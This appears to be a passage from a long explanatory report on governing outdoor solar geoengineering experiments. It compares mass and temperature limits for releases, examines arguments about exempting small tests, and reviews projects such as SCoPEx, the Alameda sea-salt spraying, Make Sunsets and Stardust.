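Uncertainty about climate sensitivity does not change which limit is stricter. Across the range of 0.5 to 1.4°C per W/m², the century rule is 7 to 20 times looser than 10⁻⁶ W/m², while a one-year rule would be 5 to 14 times stricter. If a regulator copied "100 nanokelvin" into a rule without the averaging period, the rule could be read as permitting amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

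### Which limit an experiment would reach first

An SAI experiment would reach the mass limit well before the temperature limit. The Royal Society estimates that 1°C of cooling would require 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. This implies that one tonne has an effect equivalent to 60 to 125 nanokelvin of cooling for one year, or about 1 nanokelvin averaged over a century. The National Research Council's looser estimate, that tens of millions of tons of stratospheric particles could offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, suggests a similar effect per tonne.

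At that rate, the temperature limit would allow an experiment to release 80 to 160 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, whereas the mass limit allows about one. The mass limit is ambiguous because it applies to "non-aqueous particle components", and sulphur dioxide is released as a gas that only later forms particles. A tonne of the gas yields about 1.5 tonnes of sulphuric acid, so a regulator who counted the acid would allow only about 650 kg of gas. This ambiguity is small compared with the gap between the two limits.

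Excluding water makes a much bigger difference for MCB, because seawater is only about 3.5 per cent salt. A team could spray nearly 29 tonnes of seawater before releasing 1,000 kg of salt. Given the Royal Society's model range of 0.04 to 0.7 W/m² per million tonnes of salt a year, the temperature limit would allow between 18 and 310 tonnes of salt, so the team would again reach the mass limit first.

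The answer for MCB is less certain, since those models describe spraying over large areas for long periods. A field team would pick a cloud and a day likely to give a strong response, and might get more brightening per tonne of salt. But to reach the temperature limit with 1,000 kg, it would need about 18 times as much brightening per tonne as in the most responsive model.

| Quantity that one experiment could release | Sulphur dioxide | Sea salt |
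|---|---|---|
| Under the mass limit | About 1 tonne | 1 tonne |
| Under the temperature limit, averaged over 100 years | 80 to 160 tonnes | 18 to 310 tonnes |
| Under the temperature limit, if averaged over one year | 0.8 to 1.6 tonnes | 0.2 to 3 tonnes |

The two limits would nearly coincide for sulphur dioxide with a one-year average. The ship track's effect is also about 100 nanokelvin over one year, so the committee may have had a one-year average in mind when it chose the number and added the longer period later, though nothing in its text confirms this.

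Together, the limits are stricter than Parson and Keith's exemption limit for both methods, even though the temperature limit alone is looser. A tonne of sulphur dioxide produces an annual global average forcing of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ W/m², which is 1/25 to 1/10 of Parson and Keith's limit of 10⁻⁶ W/m². The modelled forcing for a tonne of salt is between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁷ W/m².

This also makes the limits easier to enforce than they seem. With the two best-known methods, an experiment that stays within the mass limit will almost certainly stay within the temperature limit too, and an inspector can check the mass by weighing the material.

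The mass limit also compensates for a flaw in the aggregate temperature limit, which applies to each year's experiments separately even though the averaging period is a century. Ten successive years of experiments at 1 microkelvin a year would add up to 10 microkelvin over the century. That is the detection level implied by the committee's tenfold safety factor, so the factor would be used up. But the mass limit holds annual releases to 10 tonnes, and 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide adds only about 6 to 12 nanokelvin to the century average. At that rate, using up the safety factor would take at least 800 years.

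The temperature limit matters for materials that cool far more per kilogram than sulphur or salt, which might include the self-levitating particles that Keith suggested. If a tonne of them reflected sunlight as well as sulphate does but stayed up for a century, the average cooling could be around 100 nanokelvin. An experiment could then exceed the temperature limit while staying within the 1,000 kg mass limit.

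### Permission is still required below the limits

The committee's numbers are ceilings, in the terms used for the other proposals. Larger experiments cannot go ahead until a review has set new limits. There is no exemption limit, so even the smallest release needs approval.

A team planning to release 400 g of sulphur dioxide from a balloon would need a permit and an impact assessment, as well as the registration and publication that Parson and Keith wanted. The team would have to show that the test could provide critical observations that laboratory work, models and events such as volcanic eruptions could not. Reviewers would then consider whether the test addressed an open question, what benefit to expect from the results, and whether it was well timed relative to other research.

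The material must also be "relatively inert and nontoxic". The committee considered this consistent with the materials scientists were proposing: sea salt, sulphate and calcite. Including sulphate is generous, given the risk to ozone, but the committee defended it because volcanoes put much larger quantities into the stratosphere. For a newly engineered particle, this condition could be harder to meet than either numerical limit, since the committee assumed a substance already known to have low toxicity.

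Even a safe material can do damage in the wrong place. The committee's example was an MCB test that exposed a sensitive ecosystem to too much salt. It wanted every assessment to estimate how long organisms would be exposed, at what concentration, and how toxic the substance would be. The assessment therefore has to cover local effects that don't show up in a global temperature average. It also has to cover ozone, for which the committee did not set the separate limit that Morgan and Ricke had wanted.

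The National Academies also raised concerns unrelated to size. They wanted an independent assessment of social and political effects before each experiment, because the temperature limit addresses only physical effects. They also advised against large-scale work on detailed designs or prototypes of deployment equipment. They thought existing balloons and aircraft could probably carry everything that near-term stratospheric research required. A limit on mass would not stop the kind of preparation that worries opponents, because a team could develop a sprayer suitable for a whole fleet and test it with only a few kilograms of material.

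The approval process was unfinished. The committee recommended permits for all outdoor releases, but in its research agenda it called for studies of "the desirability of a permitting requirement" for SRM activities. It had already set numerical limits on outdoor experiments, but it left the question of how ethical considerations could help justify such limits to further research.

### Whether anyone adopted the limits

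The committee expected a national research programme to apply its limits. It recommended spending $100 million to $200 million over five years, enough for two or more field campaigns alongside modelling and social research. This would have been a large increase. *Academies Panel Proposes Cautious Geoengineering Research Initiative* (Schwarber, 2021) cites an estimate that the US government spent about $7 million on the subject between 2008 and 2018.

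The National Academies advise the government but cannot bind it. The Department of Energy, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration helped pay for the study, but this did not commit them to its conclusions. In Parson, Corbett and colleagues (2021), *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance*, Charles Corbett stressed that the report was only a proposal and that it was up to Congress to create the programme. He suggested a congressional hearing as the next step, partly because the report's level of detail made it hard for lawmakers to use.

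The committee wanted the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across federal agencies, to lead the work. As Schwarber notes, the committee acknowledged that the program does not directly control the agencies' budgets. The program could coordinate a shared limit, but it would need support from agency leaders and the White House to make the agencies follow it.

There is no clear evidence that any US agency has adopted the limits or held the review. In Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024), Shuchi Talati, who directs a non-profit that works on public deliberation about SRM, said the biggest problem at the time was the lack of a coordinated system for approving small field experiments. She was speaking generally rather than about the United States.

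Private funders and universities could have acted without Congress. The committee wanted every funder to make researchers follow a code of conduct that includes avoiding atmospheric experiments with "detectable climate or other environmental effects". But a funder who adopted only that wording would drop the limits on mass and the safety margin built into the temperature limit. By the committee's figures, dropping the margin would allow a test 100 times larger than the temperature limit does.

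The timetable for review is also ambiguous. The main text calls for a review within five years of establishing the research programme, while the formal recommendation says that the limits should apply for at least five years and that a panel of experts and stakeholders should then guide any revision. The five years ended in March 2026 if they began with the report's publication, but they may instead begin only when the government creates a national programme. The committee would allow larger experiments only after a review had set new limits, so a government that accepted its advice but never held the review would keep the 2021 limits indefinitely.

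## The argument for exempting tests smaller than everyday emissions

Supporters of outdoor research often make comparisons like the National Academies' ones with fireworks and fuel dumping. The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Williams (2023), in the journal Engineering, that small experiments carry almost no risk and have no measurable impact on the planet. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

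1. Small tests do less physical harm than many activities that face no comparable restriction.
2. Rules should depend on physical effects.
3. Rules based on purpose are hard to enforce and encourage researchers to hide what they are doing.
4. Tests below some size should therefore go ahead with only light duties.

Parson and Keith made this whole argument in 2013. Most of their critics accept that releasing a kilogram of sulphur would do no noticeable damage, but deny that this settles how governments should treat the test.

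### How fair the comparisons are

A fair comparison would match an experiment with an activity that releases similar material at a similar altitude, where it stays for a similar time. Most of the popular examples differ from the experiments in at least one of these ways.

| Activity | Material | Where it goes | How long it lasts | Closest SRM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in flight | Sulphur dioxide, soot, nitrogen oxides | 9 to 12 km up | Days to months | SAI, but lower down |
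| Fuel dumping | Unburnt kerosene | Usually a few km up | Days | None |
| Fireworks | Smoke and metal salts | Lowest few hundred metres | Hours to days | MCB, but with different material |
| Fish farms and sewage outfalls | Nutrients and organic waste | The sea | Varies with currents | None |
| Large volcanic eruption | Sulphur dioxide and ash | Often the stratosphere | About a year for sulphate | SAI |

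Aircraft are the best comparison among human sources. *Researchers debate whether global injection of aerosols can control global warming*, a 2017 article from the American Physical Society, repeats the claim that an airliner releases more sulphate in a minute than Keith's whole planned balloon experiment would. A large airliner burns roughly 100 kg of fuel a minute, and jet fuel typically contains about 0.05 per cent sulphur, so a minute of flight emits about 50 g of sulphur. The claim is therefore right for a release of a few tens of grams. But the original plan allowed up to a kilogram of sulphur, which is about what an airliner emits in 20 minutes.

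Altitude makes the comparison less favourable. Airliners fly in the lowest part of the stratosphere at high latitudes and below it in the tropics, whereas the balloon would have flown at about 20 km. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026), a paper from the SRM company Stardust, points out that particles last orders of magnitude longer in the stratosphere than near the ground. If they last a year at 20 km and a week near the ground, each kilogram released at 20 km should count as about 50 kg released near the ground. On that basis, a kilogram of sulphur from the balloon matches about 17 hours of flying by one airliner. This overstates the equivalent flying time, because aircraft exhaust lasts longer than a week at cruising altitude. The world's airlines together fly thousands of times that much every day.

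The correction matters more for larger tests. Reflective, a non-profit organisation that supports SRM research, describes a proposed release of 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide as less than 2 per cent of what global aviation emits in a day. Multiplied by 50, the release could equal a whole day of aviation emissions. The proposed amount is also ten times what the National Academies would allow one experiment to release, and as much as they would allow all experiments worldwide to release in a year. Reflective's predictions of the effects are better evidence of safety than its comparison with aviation. It expects the release to change the temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree and to affect ozone 30,000 times less than the La Soufrière eruption did.

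Mass is a poor basis for comparison because almost any test looks small beside a large enough polluter. Power stations, factories and ships emit tens of millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Keith and his colleagues described a ten-year climate-response experiment that would use a million tonnes of sulphur a year. That would be a minor addition by mass, but it would exert a forcing of 0.5 W/m² because the sulphur would be in the stratosphere.

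Fuel dumping is also a poor comparison because it releases little sulphur. An airliner that has to land early may release up to 53,000 kg of kerosene, 53 times the National Academies' limit. At the sulphur content assumed above, that kerosene contains less than 30 kg of sulphur, while a tonne of sulphur dioxide contains 500 kg. Most of the kerosene evaporates and breaks down in the lower atmosphere, where it reflects little sunlight and doesn't reach the ozone layer.

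Comparing a test with fireworks can make the test look better or worse than it should, depending on the harm. Firework smoke hangs close to spectators and contains metals, so it is worse for people's lungs than the same mass of sulphate at 20 km. The Stardust paper predicts that particles sinking from the stratosphere will add far less to ground-level pollution than existing sources do. But fireworks cannot damage stratospheric ozone, so the comparison offers no reassurance about the harm that most worries scientists studying new stratospheric particles.

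Parson and Keith, who used fish farms and sewage outfalls as examples, were writing about geoengineering in general, not just SRM. Their paper came soon after the village-funded ocean fertilisation project off Canada, which spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 km² of sea to feed plankton. Fish-farm waste and sewage also add nutrients to seawater, so they are reasonable comparisons for iron but not for particles in the air.

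Volcanoes are the closest match to the stratospheric tests in the material they emit and sometimes in the altitude it reaches. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025) consider a hypothetical release of 1,000 kg of sulphur dioxide in the polar stratosphere. They judge it safe partly because the 2014 Holuhraun eruption in Iceland emitted more than 100,000 kg of sulphate in a few hours. They acknowledge that the eruption's sulphate stayed in the troposphere. If each kilogram in the stratosphere is counted as 50, the eruption's output over those hours falls from about 100 times the test's to about twice, although particles released near the pole would sink sooner than the factor of 50 implies.

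A kilogram-scale test therefore does less physical harm than ordinary aviation. For tests of several tonnes, comparisons with everyday emissions are much weaker evidence, so a regulator would need a prediction of the test's own effects.

The everyday activities are also more regulated than the argument implies. Fish farms and sewage outfalls generally need permits, and regulators cap the sulphur in jet fuel. Parson and Keith made the more careful claim that these activities do not face restrictions as strict as those some opponents want for research.

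Comparing a test with everyday emissions may do little to reassure the public. *Experiments outside the lab come with new responsibilities* (Stilgoe, 2024) describes how a start-up called Planetary Technologies got the local water company's permission to add magnesium hydroxide to a wastewater pipe at St Ives, Cornwall, to remove carbon dioxide rather than reflect sunlight. Residents did not see the experiment as just another discharge, even though it used an actual sewage outfall. They learned from a national newspaper that a small test had already taken place, and in April 2023 more than 300 people protested on the beach.

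### Risks that physical limits don't measure

A few months after Parson and Keith published their proposal, Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, attacked its premise that rules should follow physical effects. In *Geoengineering: Governance Before Research Please* (2013), he accused them of proposing limits "as if the only risks that matter are physical impacts on the environment". He was more worried about lock-in, where scientists, companies and politicians with a stake in SRM make the research hard to stop. He also feared moral hazard, where the prospect of SRM weakens efforts to cut emissions. A few projects could create both risks even if each fell below the exemption limit of 10⁻⁶ W/m². An aggregate limit on forcing wouldn't help, because the projects' combined forcing would also be negligible.

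Hamilton concluded that scientists are not entitled to research SRM until there is some means of controlling its deployment. He wanted an early, comprehensive system of governance in which developing countries could raise their concerns.

He understated Parson and Keith's proposal. He wrote that they supported self-regulation and a registry for small experiments, but they had called for government authority and consistent safety rules. They justified these extra duties by arguing that society has a legitimate interest in research that builds "a capacity for planetary manipulation", however small the experiment. So Parson and Keith did not strictly follow the premise themselves. They selected tests for light treatment by their physical effect but based the remaining duties on political concern.

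Hamilton's evidence for lock-in is also thin. In the copy of the essay on his website, which includes references, he cites only one work for the claim that the risk is significant, Stephen Gardiner's book on the ethics of climate change. Elsewhere he cites a 1969 history article on technological momentum. These sources make lock-in plausible, but they don't show how likely it is or whether a balloon flight would contribute to it.

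If Hamilton is right about how lock-in happens, limiting outdoor tests is the wrong remedy. A large computer modelling programme can employ far more people than a single balloon flight and create more careers that depend on SRM. Preventing lock-in would mean controlling budgets, patents and private investment. Hamilton's argument also gives no reason to treat a test that releases one kilogram differently from one that releases a hundred.

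Parson returned to the dispute in 2021, in Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*. He accepted that the indirect risks deserve a response, but argued that nobody can refute the claim that politicians "could" misuse a technology. Learning how likely misuse is requires research, which opponents say causes the risk. He also thought the opponents' precaution was one-sided. Extreme precaution makes sense, he argued, only if the alternative is known to be acceptable, and a future with severe warming and no knowledge of SRM may not be. In that future, someone might use SRM anyway, knowing less about its effects.

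His reply is more convincing against a ban than against a delay. Researchers can get some evidence about moral hazard from surveys and the history of other technologies, without releasing anything. But a demand for governance first can easily become a permanent delay if governments are waiting for research before they write rules. In *Research Governance*, Burger and Gundlach (2016) quote a 2010 US government audit that found governance had not developed partly because there was so little research to govern. In the same year, the British government said it was too early to regulate without a clearer view of what needed regulating.

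### Two identical releases

Suppose two ships spray 100 kg of sea salt into similar clouds, using the same nozzle. One team wants to learn how air pollution affects clouds, an important uncertainty in climate forecasts, while the other wants to learn whether marine cloud brightening would work. A rule based on purpose would require only the second team to seek special approval.

The marine cloud brightening team could avoid the purpose-based rule by rewriting its grant application. The new application might still be truthful, because both questions need the same measurements.

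Burger and Gundlach describe a similar case from 2009, the Indian-German project LOHAFEX. Its scientists spread six tons of iron sulphate on the Southern Ocean to see whether the resulting algae would carry carbon into the deep sea. Germany's environment ministry opposed the project, citing an international moratorium on ocean fertilisation. The research ministry called it an "oceanographic research experiment" and said that fears of a step towards geoengineering were unjustified. The government sided with the research ministry, and the project went ahead as oceanographic research.

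Labels are also disputed in cloud brightening. Australian researchers are developing a way to shade the Great Barrier Reef during heatwaves, and SRM360 reports that they consider this local adaptation rather than solar geoengineering. However, the same sprayers could cool the planet if used on a larger scale.

Laws that define an activity by its purpose can also cover people they weren't meant to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that some recent bills in US states ban "weather modification", which people often confuse with SRM. Such a ban would cover attempts to produce rain over farmland, even though nobody involved wants to cool the Earth.

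Whether the two ships should be treated differently depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent. They do the same environmental damage, and if both teams publish, their results are equally useful to anyone who wants to build a cloud-brightening fleet. Their effects on public debate may differ, however, because journalists will report only the MCB team's work as progress towards cooling the planet. A purpose-based rule therefore makes more sense as a response to moral hazard than as a way to protect the environment or stop the technology from spreading.

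Parson and Keith's scheme has the same problem. Their registry would require advance notice of a project's "plans and goals", so the MCB team would still have a reason to describe its goal as cloud physics. Publicity can encourage concealment even without a special rule. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) quotes one of SCoPEx's lead investigators as saying, after opposition stopped a test flight, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

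Researchers can use a test's small size to justify keeping it secret. In 2009, a Russian team led by Yuri Izrael released sulphate particles from a helicopter and a truck about 200 miles south of Moscow. Burger and Gundlach report that the team told practically nobody beforehand, reasoning that a test so small and harmless fell outside the treaty against hostile environmental modification. Few scientists have tried to build on the results, and Burger and Gundlach suggest the secrecy may have reduced confidence in them. An exemption that did not require registration would encourage more secret tests.

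Regulators can sometimes enforce rules based on purpose. Grant applications, patents and pitches to investors are evidence of what a team intends. The London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, already treats commercial ocean fertilisation differently from legitimate scientific research. Enforcement is hardest when a project has several honest purposes.

Some recent proposals give intent a larger role. O'Loughlin and Visioni want researchers to say openly when they are running a test to improve simulations of SRM. They also separate experiments, which reduce uncertainty in climate models, from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment would work, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Redmond Roche and colleagues want regulators to evaluate experiments by their intent and regulatory implications. A regulator could base the amount of environmental review on a test's physical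 effect and any other disclosure requirements on its stated purpose. The two ships would then face the same environmental review, and the MCB team would gain much less from a false description.

### Whether light duties are enough

In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (*Science*, 2024), Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, ten members of the committee that Harvard created to oversee SCoPEx, argue that standardised or centralised governance, set up in advance, can reduce tensions. Their committee had to invent its own procedures for an experiment that was already under way.

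Critics of this argument do not claim that the material would have been dangerous. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati 2025) says that a test releasing about a kilogram emits far less than a plane flight, but argues that small tests become flashpoints because they raise the question of who would decide on larger ones. *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (Talati 2024) calls SRM research unique "both in perception and reality" and rejects the view that existing oversight of climate research is sufficient.

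The main disagreement with Parson and Keith is over which requirements a small test should meet. Harvard's committee reviewed finances, scientific and technical merit, legal compliance and public engagement. Parson and Keith's short list doesn't require public engagement or a check on who is paying. According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, Jinnah's university, the article's recommendations include a public body with enforcement powers, an advisory board representing different interests, and scientific review of privately funded projects. The article names the United Nations Environment Assembly as a suitable leader for international efforts.

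Public engagement could easily cost more than a balloon flight, and it is unclear whom a team should consult when the feared harm is global. Parson complained in 2021 that local opponents were claiming a veto on the basis of worldwide risks. People who might benefit from the research could claim a similar right to demand that it go ahead. With a standard procedure, researchers would know in advance whose objections count. Creating one would take time, however, because no existing international body is both able and willing to govern SRM research, according to Talati.

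McLaren and Corry also think the order of events matters. They point out that the benefits found in modelling studies depend on assuming governance that can prevent harmful or unjust use. If so, a test that improves the model does not address its most doubtful assumption. They therefore want an agreement against deployment to come first. Their earlier review, *The politics and governance of research into solar geoengineering*, argues that research is already closely tied to the politics of SRM.

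Their proposal has the same weakness as Hamilton's. They acknowledge that clashing interests have made even research controversial at the Environment Assembly, and that a single powerful country could delay a deal there for years. Still, an agreement not to deploy would require less of governments than Hamilton's comprehensive system, because no government currently plans to deploy.

Supporters of a non-use agreement oppose outdoor experiments of any size. McLaren, who signed the call for one, writes in Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* that the call also asks governments not to grant patents or support SRM in international institutions. He says most of the governance experts who signed fear that nobody could govern SRM effectively. Atmos' *Shady Science* reports that the campaign also argues that "speculative hopes" of SRM encourage lobbyists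 and governments to delay decarbonisation.

For anyone certain that SRM could never be acceptable, comparing a test with a plane flight is irrelevant, because the flight takes people somewhere while the test produces knowledge that nobody should use. But this argument requires certainty, and McLaren himself says that well-governed research might change his mind. He believes more research could be valuable and would prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban. His position allows some research, though the call itself rules out outdoor tests.

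### How a small test might lead to deployment

Many opponents describe small tests as the start of a slippery slope. Gupta (2025), a specialist in environmental governance, lists the slope from field research to deployment capability among the main problems in governing SRM, and notes that scientists hold diverse views on it. Assessing the claim requires asking what would cause a programme to grow from a kilogram of material to a million tonnes.

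The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann wrote to The Guardian in 2025 that even small trials risk developing methods that "somebody else (think Musk, Trump or Putin)" could deploy. Tests of sprayers and aircraft do carry this risk, but it has little to do with the amount released. O'Loughlin and Visioni give the example of flying a plane to see how high it can go, which would help someone planning deployment without putting any particles in the air. A limit on forcing would allow that flight. It would also allow a team to perfect a nozzle, though it would stop anyone from openly running a whole fleet.

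Money could also create a group of people who want deployment. Talati reports that Stardust, which hopes to sell its particles to governments, has raised $60 million from investors and begun lobbying the US government. According to the newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, the company planned airborne experiments for April 2026 and deployment by the end of the decade. Public funding is rising too, led by the £57 million fund of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*, a publication by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor.

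This investment is better evidence of lock-in than Hamilton had in 2013. But it came after a decade with very few outdoor releases, so investors evidently didn't need a series of successful small tests first. Stopping such tests now would probably do little to discourage them. A size limit that investors expected to last might discourage them more, because the company could not sell large-scale cooling while the limit was in force.

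Moral hazard could act more slowly. If voters hear that cooling the planet looks feasible, governments may cut emissions less, and the extra warming would strengthen the case for SRM. This effect depends on what people hear about a test, and a controversial test that releases a kilogram of material can attract more attention than an uncontroversial one that releases a tonne. No limit on test size would interrupt the effect, and the breakpoints that Herzog and Parson suggested would not control public expectations either.

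In its most literal form, the slippery slope is a series of tests, each only slightly larger than the last. *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection* uses a dataset of proposed SAI activities and finds a gap of seven orders of magnitude in mass between the largest experiments and plans for early deployment. A single jump that large could not go unnoticed, but a programme could also get there through seven tenfold increases.

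Ocean fertilisation is a useful precedent. Scientists ran 13 field experiments between 1993 and 2009, and the results made large-scale use less attractive. One of them, LOHAFEX, added to the evidence that iron does not effectively remove enough carbon dioxide to help the climate. Scientific projects did not grow ever larger, as they would have if research led down a slope towards deployment. The village-funded project of 2012 spread more than ten times as much material as LOHAFEX, but its backers wanted salmon and carbon credits and worked outside normal scientific controls. The case therefore gives more support to the fear that somebody else will use an idea than to the fear that researchers will drift into deployment.

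Political support also seems to weaken as experiments get larger. The Salata Institute (2024), a climate research centre at Harvard, finds that indoor research is relatively uncontroversial, small outdoor experiments have less support, and large ones meet wide opposition. If that pattern lasts, it will be harder to win support for each step up in size, but successful small tests could make larger ones seem normal.

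A ceiling is well suited to stopping this kind of escalation, but its level matters. Parson and Keith's ceiling corresponds to about 40,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year by the Harvard workshop's figures, and to more by the Royal Society's. A programme that began with one kilogram could therefore grow at least forty-millionfold before reaching it, and their proposal has no rule for most of that range. Under the National Academies' limit of 1,000 kg, the same programme could grow only a thousandfold before someone had to publicly justify a change.

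## What happened to experiments far below the proposed limits

Most outdoor projects so far have been far smaller than the 1,000 kg limit that the National Academies proposed for a single experiment, but opponents still stopped two well-known university projects, one of them over a flight that would have released nothing. Meanwhile, a company that sells "cooling credits" has put more than 140 kg of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere.

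| Project | Material released | Place and timing | Outcome | Share of 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx, planned release | 100 g to about 2 kg of calcium carbonate or sulphuric acid | One balloon flight, no final site | Abandoned March 2024 | 1/10,000 to 1/500 |
| SCoPEx, equipment test | None | Kiruna, Sweden; one balloon flight in 2021 | Called off | 0 |
| Alameda | Sea salt, in "very small quantities" | A ship docked in California; from April 2024 | Stopped within two months | About 1/250 per hour of spraying (estimate) |
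| Make Sunsets, average balloon | 0.9 kg of sulphur dioxide | Mexico, then the US; open-ended | Still launching in February 2026 | About 1/1,100 |
| Make Sunsets, 160 balloons | 140 kg of sulphur dioxide | Since February 2023 | As above | About 1/7 |
| Stardust, test inside an aircraft | None | 18 km up; location undisclosed | No current plans | 0 |

### SCoPEx

David Keith and Frank Keutsch, who led SCoPEx at Harvard, first hoped to fly from Tucson, Arizona. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* reports that the pandemic made it hard to schedule balloon operators, so Keith and Keutsch looked elsewhere. In December 2020, they announced a flight from Kiruna, in far northern Sweden, with the Swedish Space Corporation. It would test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles.

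*Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022), by three researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, gives the fullest account of the opposition. In February 2021, environmental groups wrote to Swedish ministries and the space corporation, arguing that the test would violate international guidelines. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, complained that nobody had sought their agreement and argued that a small test "cannot be treated in isolation" from the project's overall aims.

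Accounts differ on who called off the flight. Low and colleagues write that the Harvard team agreed to suspend it, while Undark attributes the decision to the Swedish space agency and SRM360 attributes it to the Swedish government. None of these accounts gives fear of physical damage from the flight as a reason.

The team had planned some public consultation. Its advisory committee wanted broad discussions about where the research might lead politically, which the team considered vague and restrictive. The team and the committee compromised on talks with local people about local concerns and the governance of research, but the protests began before any talks were held. Keutsch gave up the project in March 2024. Keith told Undark that the team had "tried to be too open" and that heavy press coverage had helped end the experiment.

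### Alameda

The following month, a team from the University of Washington began an experiment with much less publicity. It put a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California, and released a mist of sea salt to study how the particles moved. Poulin writes in *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback* that the city council did not know about the project until The New York Times reported it. Keith suggested that the team's secrecy may have been a reaction to what had happened to SCoPEx.

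The team said that its "very small quantities" of mist were not designed to alter clouds or local weather. A rough calculation supports this. Engineers have aimed to build cloud-brightening sprayers that emit about 10¹⁵ salt grains a second. If each grain is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across when dry, such a sprayer would release about 1 g of salt a second, or 4 kg an hour. It would have to run continuously for ten days to release 1,000 kg.

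Mongabay's *Don't even study it* (2024) reports that the city's own consultants found the spraying would not affect human health or wildlife. The council still voted unanimously to stop it in June 2024, citing a lack of transparency. Wake Smith, a climate researcher who lectures at Yale, called this "the pitchfork brigades run amok" and said it was hard to imagine a more harmless experiment. He is probably right about the harm, but that doesn't answer the complaint that the team had not kept the city informed.

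Keith blames too much openness for one failure and suggests that too little contributed to the other. These explanations can both be true, because talking to journalists is different from consulting the people who live nearby. Neither team had secured local agreement before its plans became news.

### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Make Sunsets has needed much less cooperation from others. Its staff fill weather balloons by hand with helium and sulphur dioxide, and the company sells each gram of the gas as a credit. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* reports more than 870 buyers and classifies the project as "Non-Scientific".

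The company says a gram offsets the warming from about one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. The Royal Society's estimate for sulphur dioxide and the National Academies' estimate for carbon dioxide imply that a gram offsets only 0.1 to 0.2 tonnes, so each credit overstates the cooling by a factor of five to ten. By the same estimates, the 140 kg released by the first 160 balloons since February 2023 would cool the planet by less than 20 billionths of a degree for a year.

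Governments have still responded. Mexico announced in 2023 that it intended to ban SRM deployment after the company launched balloons there, and the company moved to Nevada and California. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information under the Clean Air Act, saying it did not know where the company launched its balloons or obtained its gas. The EPA later described the total released, about 0.1 tons by May 2025, as "an extraordinarily low amount", but said it was reviewing what powers it could use.

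The launches continued for at least ten months after the EPA's demand. By February 2026, Make Sunsets claimed on its website to have launched 213 balloons, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). A lack of money may now be a bigger threat to the company than regulation. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left, enough to last until about January 2028.

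Stardust has far more money but has done much less outdoors. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A 2023 investor presentation mentioned low-altitude outdoor experiments that the company had not made public. The company told SRM360 that it was testing measuring equipment with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows, and that it did not consider these tests SRM experiments. SRM360's *Stardust* lists them as outdoor experiments because they seemed intended to help develop the ability to deploy SRM.

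Stardust's next reported plan was to fly a modified jet at 18 km, draw in stratospheric air and test the company's particles inside the aircraft without releasing any. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told DW in February 2026 that no outdoor testing would take place for now.

The company has since concentrated on publishing. It released its own safety principles in April (Hiar 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*) and described its silica and calcium carbonate particles in May. In October, the Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) still called the technology untested. On 3 December, the physicist Doron Kushnir and three co-authors, who also wrote one of the papers Stardust released in May, argued in Lawfare that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools needed for any decision on SRM. They present this as useful even though the world has not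 decided whether to use SRM (Kushnir 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*).

### The pattern in 21 experiments

Low and colleagues examined whether disputes like those over SCoPEx follow a pattern. They screened 44 experiments that scientists or companies had conducted or announced since 1990 and compared 21 in depth. Three of the 21 involved stratospheric aerosols, three involved marine clouds and one involved protecting ice. The other 14 aimed to remove carbon dioxide, four by fertilising the ocean and ten by spreading minerals that absorb the gas. For each case, they looked at the original design, any opposition, how the organisers responded and what the episode meant for later experiments.

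Many of the study's cases were chosen because they had caused controversy, so it can't show what proportion of experiments meets opposition. It also doesn't test statistically whether larger experiments meet more opposition. It is better evidence of how opposition works once it begins.

A small alliance of campaign groups led most of the visible opposition, whatever the technology. Its members included the ETC Group, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Center for International Environmental Law. They developed arguments they could reuse against each new project: that it would start a slippery slope, cause local harm, lack consent and break a UN "moratorium". They pressured the government hosting the experiment, whose international reputation was at stake. Many scientists shared their concerns but did not use their tactics.

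Researchers usually defended their experiments by pointing to physical thresholds, expert reviews and the separation of science from politics. This defence did not address the main objection. Low and colleagues conclude that opponents of small tests worry that they will normalise solar geoengineering and eventually lead to its deployment, rather than about the "negligible and localized" physical risks. Katharine Ricke, who helped devise the allowed zone, told Undark that there was "very well-founded anxiety" about what such experiments would lead to.

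In 2012, scientists in the British project SPICE planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon 1 km high, as a small test of equipment that might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere. The release would have counted as 0 kg under the National Academies' mass limit, which excludes water. The ETC Group campaigned against the test, and the project's leaders cancelled it. They said they did so because a patent application related to the technology created a conflict of interest, but campaigners also claimed credit.

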